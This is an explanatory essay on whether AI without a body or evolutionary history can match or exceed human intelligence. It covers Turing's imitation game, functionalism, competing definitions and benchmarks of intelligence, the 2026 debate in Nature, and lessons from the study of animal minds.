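# Can AI Without a Human Body or Evolutionary History Match or Exceed Human Intelligence?

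## The question and the background it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems hold conversations, write computer programs and operate software. They have no human body, and natural selection did not shape them. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued since the first electronic computers about whether such a system can match or exceed human intelligence.

Helen Keller, the American author and activist, lost her sight and hearing at the age of nineteen months. Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev explain in *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?* that touch becomes the main channel to the outside world for a child in that position. Keller's education built on the senses she still had. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model that Anthropic released in September 2026, can take in writing and pictures but has never touched anything. According to Anthropic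 (2026), it was trained on data from the public internet, other public and private sources, and the output of other models. The model can write about the world, as Keller did, but people disagree about how far its kind of learning can go and whether the model lacks something that only a body supplies.

People often confuse three questions in this disagreement. The first is whether "more intelligent" has any clear meaning when comparing things as different as a person and a language model. The second is whether human-level ability depends on a body, or on structure that evolution built into the human brain. The third is whether some human capacities are impossible for any machine in principle. An answer to one does not settle the others. A researcher can hold that intelligence needs a body and still expect robots to reach the human level. A logician who thinks that mathematics has revealed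 a limit on all computers will think the limit also applies to a computer with a robot body.

A human-level system does as well as people at a stated range of tasks, regardless of how it works. A human-like system works the way human minds do, with similar strengths and errors. Consciousness, meaning subjective experience, is a separate question, since people can see that a chess program beats its author without deciding whether it feels anything.

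### Turing's game

Discussion usually starts from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), by the British mathematician Alan Turing. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to argue about and replaced it with a game. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake and the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, which gives the familiar contest between a machine and a human. In one sample exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong by 100, which fits Turing's later remark that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in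 arithmetic.

Turing deliberately hid the players' bodies in his game. He thought typed messages drew a fairly sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities, and he saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. He did not want to penalise a machine for failing in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The game therefore assumes that intellect is separate enough from the body to be examined alone. Efimov and colleagues reject this assumption. They argue that Turing's "wall" reduces the hidden partner to a limited set of verbal responses, and that it led generations of AI researchers to focus on language.

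Turing left the body out partly for practical reasons. In *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks points to an earlier paper that Turing wrote in 1948, which was not published until 1970. In it, Turing imagined replacing every part of a man with machinery: television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels, and an immense computer controlling the whole from a distance. He thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine but judged it too slow, so he proposed to find out what a brain more or less without a body could do in games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics.

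Passing Turing's imitation game is some evidence that a machine thinks, but failing it shows little, which matters for systems as unlike people as language models. A man pretending to be a computer would give himself away at once by his slow arithmetic, and a machine might likewise fail to pass for human while doing something that deserves to be called thinking. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play the game well. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Language models have since passed versions of the game, though William Rapaport (2026) points out in *Has AI Succeeded?* that there are only various Turing-like tests, which differ in their rules and in how suspicious the judges are.

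Much of the 1950 paper consists of replies to nine objections:

1. Theological: thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God gave to people and not to machines.
2. "Heads in the sand": thinking machines would be dreadful, so let us hope that they are impossible.
3. Mathematical: results such as Gödel's theorem limit what machines can do, and human minds escape the limit.
4. Consciousness: a machine that writes a sonnet without feeling anything is no equal of a brain.
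5. Various disabilities: a machine will never be kind, have a sense of humour, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream.
6. Lady Lovelace's: a machine originates nothing.
7. Continuity: nerve signals vary smoothly, while digital machines move in steps.
8. Informality: no set of rules covers what a person should do in every situation, so people are not machines.
9. Extrasensory perception: some people are telepathic and machines are not. (Turing took the evidence seriously and suggested a telepathy-proof room.)

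Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view, and said this was why he worked so hard to point out the fallacies in opposing views.

### How engineers make a current system

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text. The network is a long series of arithmetic operations, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers set the weights in stages.

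In pretraining, software cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one. The penalty for each guess is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. If the text is "The kettle was too hot to touch" and the network gives "touch" a probability of 0.6, the penalty is about 0.51 (using natural logarithms); at 0.9 it is about 0.11. An optimisation procedure then shifts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Nobody tells the network what a kettle is, and it picks up information about kettles because that improves its predictions. Many models also learn from pictures. Software divides each image into patches, turns the patches into lists of numbers and feeds them in alongside the text.

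Rapaport calls the result, to a first approximation, a kind of super-autocomplete. That accurately describes the pretraining task, but it leaves open what a network has to compute internally to do the task well. Much of the later disagreement is about this question.

After pretraining, a network can continue text but is not yet a reliable assistant. In post-training, engineers train it further, partly on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, which a person, another model or an automatic checker scores. The training procedure then changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers increasingly use post-training to improve models' abilities, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on an international scientific review of AI.

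Turing proposed building a machine with something like a child's mind and educating it with a reward signal that makes whatever came just before it more likely to happen again. He noted that defining reward this way does not assume the machine has feelings. He also recognized that a pupil that hears only yes or no cannot receive more information than the number of signals, so the teacher needs another channel as well. For an LLM, pretraining is that other channel, and it corrects the model at every token before any reward is given.

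An agent is a model that software has connected to tools. The model writes a command, such as a line of code or a click on a screen. Other software carries it out and returns the result as text or a picture of the screen, and the model continues from that result. An agent therefore acts, receives the results of its actions and can correct its mistakes, although everything it acts on may be inside a computer.

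"Without a body" covers a wide range of systems. Some models have only processed text. Others receive photographs, or sound and video from microphones and cameras. Still others control a simulated body in a space where objects fall and walls block the way. A robot has a body, though not a human one. The more demanding accounts of embodiment require a body that the system must keep alive, and robots usually don't have one. An argument that a text-only model cannot learn what "heavy" means may have little force against a model that has moved many simulated boxes.

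Efimov and colleagues distinguish verbal from non-verbal and virtual from physical, which gives four areas in which a machine can work. A text chatbot works in the verbal virtual area, and a program that plays computer games works in the non-verbal virtual one. They reserve the term "artificial general intelligence" for a robot that can achieve its goals in all four. A system that outdid every human scientist but worked only through a computer would therefore not qualify, so part of their conclusion follows from how they define the term.

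### Functionalism and multiple realizability

The main philosophical reason for taking a positive answer seriously is functionalism, the view that what makes something a belief, a desire or a pain is what it does, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple example in which pain is whatever state injury usually causes and that makes a creature think its body is damaged, want the state to stop, and wince or moan unless a stronger desire prevents it. In people, a certain kind of nerve activity may play this role. On this view, a silicon-based Martian with a state that played the same role would also be in pain.

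Functionalism competes with the identity theory, which holds that each type of mental state is a type of brain state, as water is H2O. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Hilary Putnam's 1967 reply to that theory introduced multiple realizability into the philosophy of mind, the thesis that one kind of mental state can occur in many kinds of physical stuff. Putnam argued that mammals, reptiles and molluscs presumably all get hungry, though their brains are very different. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in people and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees. The standard analogy is a computer's "copy" command, which runs on many sorts of hardware with no single physical process common to them all.

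Most theorists treat this as an empirical claim, and some of the evidence for it has turned out weaker than it looked. Experimenters redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the animals could still see. But they saw much worse than ordinary ferrets, and their hearing cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. This makes the experiment weaker evidence that different kinds of tissue can perform the same function, because the substitute tissue worked partly by becoming more like the original.

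Even if functionalism is true, it would only make human-level machines possible. Whether any machine meets the condition it sets, or whether engineers could build one that does, is a separate question. The roles may also be more demanding than they first appear. The definition of pain above includes injury and wincing, so a functionalist can hold that some mental states require a body. And if the roles include enough detail about how cells work, perhaps only living cells can fill them.

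Rejecting functionalism does not establish that AI cannot match human intelligence. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) classifies objections to conscious machines by whether they concern a system's inputs and outputs, the procedure that connects them, or the physical material. Two sorting programs can produce the same ordered list by different procedures, and either can run on different chips. Human-level ability concerns the outputs a system produces for given inputs. An argument that silicon is the wrong material may therefore be a serious objection to machine consciousness without affecting what the machine can do. To count against human-level ability, the argument has to identify something the machine will fail to do because of its material.

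### Four meanings of "cannot"

Someone who says that machines cannot understand a joke may mean any of four things. The mildest is that no machine understands one yet. Turing set this claim aside because he wanted to know whether any imaginable computer would do well in his game, not just the computers of 1950.

A stronger claim is that machines will not reach human-level intelligence by present methods, such as predicting text. Critics such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun have made arguments of this type, and Campero and colleagues observe that they can be used in two ways. A pessimist may infer that every digital approach will share the faults of the current ones. Someone else may use those faults to guide the search for a better method, in which case the argument is no objection to machines reaching that level.

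A still stronger claim is that no digital computer can match human intelligence by any method. Turing explained that one digital computer, given enough storage and speed, can mimic every machine that moves in steps between distinct states, so this claim cannot rest on the details of one design. It requires an ability that no program can produce, or a feature of brains that digital steps cannot approximate closely enough. Turing considered whether the smooth variation of nerve signals was such a feature and was not persuaded. A digital machine could not predict exactly what a continuous one would print when asked for the value of π, but it could choose among 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and so on with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would struggle to tell the two machines apart. Rapaport holds that AI will fall short in principle only if someone shows an essential aspect of cognition to be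 non-computable, and that no argument to this effect has won general acceptance. He may well be right about the state of the debate, but the lack of an accepted impossibility proof does not prove that such AI is possible.

The strongest claim is that no artifact could match human intelligence. The theological objection is one version of this claim, and the view that only a living thing can have a mind is another. Defenders of the claim have to say what counts as an artifact. Turing noted that biologists might one day raise a complete person from a single skin cell, and that few people would call this constructing a thinking machine. This difficulty was one of his reasons for allowing only digital computers in the imitation game.

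One clear success by a machine at some ability refutes all four claims for that ability, while even persistent failure directly supports only "not yet". Turing suspected that people reach the stronger claims by generalising from the machines they have seen. The machines of his day were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different. He thought many of their limits came from small storage.

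### Necessary, helpful, or merely human

"Intelligence needs a body" is similarly ambiguous. It may mean that nothing without a body can reach human-level ability. A single bodiless system with that ability would refute this claim. It may instead mean that a body helps a system learn faster, from less data or with fewer blind spots. Bodiless success is compatible with this second claim, and the relevant evidence would compare learning with and without a body. Turing's 1948 remark about the "sure" way fits this reading. Or the statement may only describe how people became intelligent. Human infants learn by grasping, crawling and putting things in their mouths, and this could fully explain how they learn without implying that machines need bodies.

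Turing cited Helen Keller in support of his view that a machine pupil could do without legs and eyes, provided that it and its teacher could communicate in both directions. Her case shows that sight and hearing are unnecessary for a high level of intellect, at least after the first nineteen months of life, but not that a body is unnecessary, since she had one and learned through it. Efimov and colleagues add that she also had a human child's inherited inclination towards language.

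They also describe a case that seemed to go further. In the 1970s Soviet publicists celebrated four students from a boarding school for the deaf-blind at Zagorsk who went on to graduate in psychology from Moscow State University. All four had lost their sight and hearing only after learning to speak, and two could still hear a little while the other two could still see a little. Official accounts nevertheless described them as deaf and blind from birth and without any mental life until their teachers created it. Nobody can find a human learner with no body at all, so human cases can narrow down which senses matter but cannot test whether a body is necessary for intelligence.

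Efimov and colleagues observe that minds arose only in organisms that move about actively, in animals and not in plants. They infer that comprehensive knowledge of the world seems impossible without physical interaction. But the way minds arose on Earth supports this conclusion only if no other process could produce what movement produced. Training on the records left by creatures that did move is an obvious candidate for another process.

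Evolution, too, may be necessary for intelligence, helpful, or just the way humans became intelligent. Turing compared the design of his child machine to hereditary material, changes in the design to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be faster than natural selection, because someone who can trace a weakness to its cause does not have to wait for a chance mutation to fix it. His plan also relied on a guess that children's brains hold "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If they hold a great deal of mechanism, training has to produce that structure in the machine or succeed without it.

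## What it would mean to match or exceed human intelligence

Turing's game tests only conversation. To say that a machine matches people more generally, someone has to decide which tasks count and how to combine the results. Researchers have made these decisions very differently, so a system can look close to human by one definition and far from it by another.

### Success across all possible environments

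Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would work for people, dogs, robots and chatbots alike. They define intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this exact, they describe every situation as an exchange of signals. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the exchange repeats. The agent can be a program, an animal or a person pressing keys. Its universal intelligence is

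Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

where:

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is an environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ.
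- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.

Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for 1/1,024 as much. Some such weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter base their weighting on Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. People who see the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 usually continue with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test.

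IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure, since chess is only one fairly complex environment and it is useless in the others. A simple program that tries actions and keeps a table of which ones brought rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter do not assume people would do well either, since much of the human brain specialises in handling information from the human senses. They suggest some learning algorithms might not be far behind.

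Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. The ranking of two agents can also change with the reference computer. If that computer had the rules of chess built in as a single command, chess would become a simple environment and Deep Blue would rank higher. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this problem but expect it to matter little for highly capable agents if the reference computer is simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their appeal to Occam's razor altogether. Even if that appeal is sound, the score may have little to do with human work, since a hospital ward is a very complicated environment and would have almost no weight.

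### Learning a lot from a little

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes intelligence from skill, which is what a system can do at a given moment. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had, and how far the test differed from the practice. By this definition, if two systems begin with similar knowledge and get similar practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

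Chollet gives a formula for the distance between practice and test, which he calls generalization difficulty. Take the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice situations, and the shortest program that does well enough on the test. Then

generalization difficulty = H(test program | practice program) ÷ H(test program)

where H is again the length of the shortest description, and the vertical bar means that the practice program comes free. Suppose the test program takes 1,000 bits, and 300 bits are enough to produce it from the practice program. The difficulty is then 0.3. It is zero if the practice program already passes the test.

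Chollet's definition gives a model that became an expert by reading more than anyone could in a lifetime less credit than a student who reached the same level with a few textbooks. The definition also assigns each task a value, which he acknowledges is a subjective frame of reference. Someone measuring human-like intelligence would assign high values to tasks that matter to people and zero to the rest. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that such a broad concept can be reduced to it.

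Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles put part of this into practice. In ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, the player enters a small game with no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the human baseline is the second-best of ten first-time players. A machine's score on a level is (human actions ÷ machine actions)², capped at 1, so a machine that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1%.

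Every leading model tested on ARC-AGI-3 in March scored below 1%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that the model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness and used 51.7% fewer actions per level than human solvers.

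These scores measure how well a model uses its experience inside a new game. They don't count the enormous amount of text it learned from beforehand or its reasoning between moves, so they cover only part of Chollet's definition. Developers could also have trained later models on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Claude Opus 5 improved much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. When one game combined its rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than the earlier Opus 4.8.

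### A human test battery for machines

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the quality of its thinking. Its list of ten abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over more than a century by analysing which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

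| Ability | Example | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reversing a list of numbers | 2 | 4 |
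| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Solving a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Transcribing a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Both models are now old. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for these two, so there is no official figure for current systems. They also warn against relying on the total score. A system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores, and they call their equal weights one of many possible choices.

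That choice has a large effect. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. Its score would be about 68% if those three abilities made up half of the total, and about 46% if they made up a tenth.

Researchers also choose which abilities to include. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares their list with a version of the theory with sixteen broad abilities, and notes that they dropped six physical or sensory ones, including smell. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives sensorimotor ability half of the total weight. A chatbot that scored 90% on every thinking task but could not sense or move would get 45% on that measure, or 90%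 if the sensorimotor half were left out. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rightly separates the theory, which psychologists developed without AI in mind, from the later decisions about weights and pass marks.

### Strange intelligence

The weights given to different abilities can decide which of two systems comes out ahead. For example, a hypothetical System A is excellent at written problems but forgets most of what happened last week and can barely handle objects. System B is mediocre at mathematics but has a good memory and skilful hands.

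| | Written problems | Remembering a long project | Handling objects | Total, weights 60/30/10 | Total, weights 40/30/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 40 | 10 | **70** | 53 |
| System B | 50 | 70 | 90 | 60 | **68** |

If memory counts for 30% of the total score, system A ranks higher whenever written problems count for more than 52%. Changing the weights can therefore reverse the ranking even if both systems stay the same, and no experiment could show that a weight of 52% is too high or too low.

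In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They see no correct way to sort and weigh the great many possible goals and environments, so if one plausible model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another equally plausible model will give a very different score. They think more elaborate formulas, such as one that penalises a very low score on any important task, would be just as arbitrary.

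Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence". AI is likely to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman and subhuman performance in ways people do not expect, sometimes within a single subject. An image classifier might confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, a mistake no person would make. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that such errors do not prove a lack of general intelligence, since people fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes that they lack it. The same reasoning counts against enthusiasts, because a high IQ score may go along with wider abilities in people but need not in a machine.

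Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument counts against a single ranking of all possible minds. Legg and Hutter offer a principled way to choose the weights for different tasks, but they still have to choose a reference computer. Many comparisons are still possible. If one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, it cannot rank lower under any set of weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a chess program is narrower than a person on almost any plausible measure. They also expect people to keep some advantages as long as machines have a different architecture, but this prediction does not follow from the argument about weights.

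### Is human intelligence general?

Using humans as the standard for general intelligence assumes that humans have it. In December 2025 the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the concept of general intelligence, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly disagreed, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reported. According to a summary on the trading platform Webull, LeCun regards humans as extremely specialised. He granted that a brain could in theory carry out any computation, but said that it is hopelessly inefficient at most of them and can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. Hassabis pointed out that humans evolved to hunt and gather but went on to invent chess, science and modern engineering.

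The fraction is tiny. Ten yes-or-no inputs can occur in 1,024 combinations, so there are 2^1,024 functions that assign a yes or no to each combination, a number with 309 digits. But the same limit applies to every finite machine. Almost all of these functions have no pattern, so the only way to describe one is to list its answers, and a mind loses little by being unable to represent them. LeCun's argument therefore shows that no finite system is completely general, but it doesn't establish how broad human abilities are on problems that have some structure.

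Hassabis's examples are evidence that people can solve a broad range of such problems, but the evidence is biased because people can necessarily do anything they have invented. Modern engineering is also the work of many generations who used writing, and no individual could have produced it. LeCun called the disagreement largely semantic and objected mainly to using "general" to mean "human-level". The Decoder reports in *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* that he has since co-written a paper proposing that replacement.

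Psychologists use "general" in another sense. Pothos and Widdows (2025) recount in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* that Charles Spearman proposed a general factor behind test scores in 1904, that Louis Thurstone listed seven separate abilities in 1938, and that later theories combined the two in a hierarchy. All these theories try to explain why some people do better on tests than others. Even if a single factor explained every difference between people, human minds might still be narrow compared with other possible minds.

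### The dispute in *Nature*

In a February 2026 *Nature* comment, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that LLMs already have general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they think general intelligence requires breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They don't think it requires perfection, mastery of everything, a human way of thinking or superhuman ability, since individual people have general intelligence without being perfect or superhuman.

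Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. In a March 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The expert tier includes performing at gold-medal level in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The superhuman tier consists of revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make. They say that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that this is more than anyone demands of a person.

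Their definition is applied inconsistently. In the discussion at Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story noticed that they start from a system able to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later dismiss tasks involving movement as an anthropocentric demand. If human tasks set the standard, being human is not a good enough reason to exclude some of them. They also set aside LLMs' inefficient learning, arguing that a chess master who needed ten years to learn is as good as one who needed a single year. The two are equally skilled at chess, but on Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent. Their argument therefore supports only a narrower claim, that LLMs perform at a high level across a wide range of intellectual work.

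Chen and colleagues also argue that people judge one another's intelligence by behaviour and should judge machines in the same way. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the Daily Nous discussion that a large enough look-up table could give all the right typed answers without being intelligent. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10^80 possible twenty-word messages, so nobody could build such a table, but Maudlin thinks its size is irrelevant. The example shows that intelligence must mean more than producing the right outputs, but outputs can still be good evidence of intelligence, because a machine small enough to build has to get its answers in some other way. Maudlin also cites LLMs as proof that an unintelligent system can manage with far less than a gigantic table, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

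Maudlin makes a better point when he says that the origin of a behaviour matters. Someone who knows that a shop sells wax fruit has reason to doubt that its apples are real. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, similarly complains that engineers build LLMs to look intelligent and then cite the appearance as evidence. This weakens fluent conversation as evidence of intelligence. The objection is much weaker for tasks where success does not depend on a reader's impression, such as writing code, which Salvaggio grants either runs or does not.

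Alfredo Vannacci (2026) raises a different objection in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. He calls the symmetry between minds and models "fictitious". He argues that nobody fully understands how human minds produce behaviour, so intelligence has no competing explanation. Engineers do know that LLMs work by statistical optimisation of token prediction, and he considers this enough to explain what LLMs do. In his view, establishing AGI would require evidence of behaviour that this mechanism cannot fully account for.

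A test of machine intelligence should not require behaviour that the machine's mechanism can't explain. No machine could pass such a test, because its mechanism accounts for everything it does. People would fail it too if neuroscience one day explained the brain completely, yet they would be no less intelligent than before. Knowing a network's training task also does not explain how it solves a problem, just as knowing that natural selection favours reproduction does not explain how a person does long division.

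Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expand on their reply in *Nature* in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that Chen and colleagues confuse success on benchmarks with intelligence, which historically meant flexible and reliable competence in new situations. Similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs of people, including ones they had never seen, but few would take this as evidence of flexible reasoning. In a more recent comparison, LLMs often gave news sources the same final ratings as human judges, but remained confident where the evidence was thin and people withheld judgement.

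These are good reasons to doubt that LLMs are human-like, but weaker reasons to deny that they are human-level. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter for the original meaning of general intelligence, but that definition depends only on the rewards an agent collects, whatever its inner workings. It therefore does not support their objection to judging intelligence by behaviour, though it does support their demand for tests in a wide range of unfamiliar situations.

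They also made factual claims, and 2026 has been hard on several of them:

- **Mathematics.** They played down the open problems that LLMs had solved as partly obscure and within reach of existing techniques. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding and well-known problem, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions. Obscurity no longer explains the results.
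- **Long tasks.** They said that models struggle with long-horizon reasoning. The same model has finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, which takes a long series of connected decisions, so this is no longer true as a general statement.
- **New situations.** They said that models do not transfer their abilities without tuning for the task. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 came with a harness that nobody had tailored to OpenAI's model. The weaker results on private puzzles leave room for doubt about how far such gains extend.
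- **Everyday usefulness.** They saw a wide gap between test scores and practical work. On OpenAI's test of everyday tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 49.3% and GPT-6 Astra 80%, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. The gap has narrowed.

Their point about reliability still holds. On a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Scaffolding also still matters, as the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores shows. Chen and colleagues concede that LLMs do not form their own goals, and compare them to an oracle that speaks only when consulted. Both sides accept this but disagree about whether intelligence requires such goals.

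### Task by task, across a profile, or in kind

On a single task, a machine matches people if it does as well as a stated group of them under stated conditions. The result depends heavily on which group is chosen. ARC Prize uses the second-best of ten beginners, Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, and the highest tier of Chen and colleagues would exclude nearly everyone. The result also depends on how success is counted, since a machine may beat the average person on its best attempt but be less reliable over five attempts.

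When intelligence is treated as a profile of abilities, a machine matches people if it reaches the human standard on every ability in a stated list, and exceeds them if it also does better on some. Both claims depend on which abilities are listed, but neither requires weighting them. A machine that is far ahead in mathematics and far behind in memory neither matches nor exceeds people in this sense, whatever its total score. Superintelligence is a much stronger claim, usually defined as greatly exceeding people in virtually every domain of interest.

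Matching people in kind means being human-like, and it is hard to see what "exceed" could mean in this sense, because nothing can be more like a human than a human is. People sometimes use "in kind" differently, to describe a machine that can do what no person could do in any amount of time. Speed alone would not qualify. If a machine found in an hour a proof that would have taken mathematicians twenty years, it would not exceed them in kind, because they could have found the proof themselves.

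## What the study of animal minds teaches about comparing intelligences

Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, have worked for more than a century on how to judge an intelligence that may not work like a human one. AI researchers have faced this problem more recently. Comparative psychologists have sometimes given animals too much credit and sometimes too little, and they first made many of their rules to correct particular mistakes.

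### Too much credit and too little

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse, Clever Hans, that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A committee of experts watched and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans was usually right when the questioner knew it and usually wrong otherwise. Pfungst noticed that people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and unintentionally straightened up when the taps reached the right number. Hans had learned to stop tapping when he saw that movement, not to do arithmetic. Experimenters now try to prevent such cues by making sure the animal's handler doesn't know the right answer.

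The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had proposed a rule against such mistakes in 1894. Morgan's canon tells researchers not to explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. His fox terrier, Tony, could open a gate by putting his head through the railings and lifting the latch. Morgan had seen Tony push his head through many gaps before he lifted the latch by chance, but a visitor who had not seen this might have thought that the dog understood latches. The canon is harder to apply to an LLM, because it needs a scale from lower to higher faculties. The phrase "it only predicts the next word" describes the LLM's training task rather than a faculty, so it is not a lower explanation in Morgan's sense.

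A researcher who worries only about giving animals or machines too much credit will give them too little. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, describes a bias he calls "anthropofabulation", which means judging animals or machines against an inflated picture of human ability. In some comparisons of children and chimpanzees, the children sat on a familiar caregiver's lap and interacted with their own species, while the chimpanzees faced human strangers from behind Plexiglas. Experimenters overlooked the difference because they assumed that human performance didn't depend on such comforts.

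Buckner finds the same bias in criticism of neural networks. Some critics say that networks do not "really" learn because they cannot use formal definitions to justify what they have learned, as a mathematics student can in a proof. By that standard, children do not really learn to walk or talk. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a similar double standard in grammar tests, where researchers may expect near-perfect scores from a model while excusing people's mistakes as slips.

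Buckner is less convincing when he defends networks against the complaint that they need too much data. He argues that an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees 6,000 to 7,200 views of it, at ten to twelve images a second, and that because the brain can replay these views during sleep, tens of thousands of examples would be a fair count. But successive views of one toy are nearly identical, so an infant learns less from them than from the same number of different toys. The Go program AlphaGo played more than 100 million games against itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Counting positions instead of games would raise both numbers and leave the ratio at about 2,000 to 1.

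### Performance and competence

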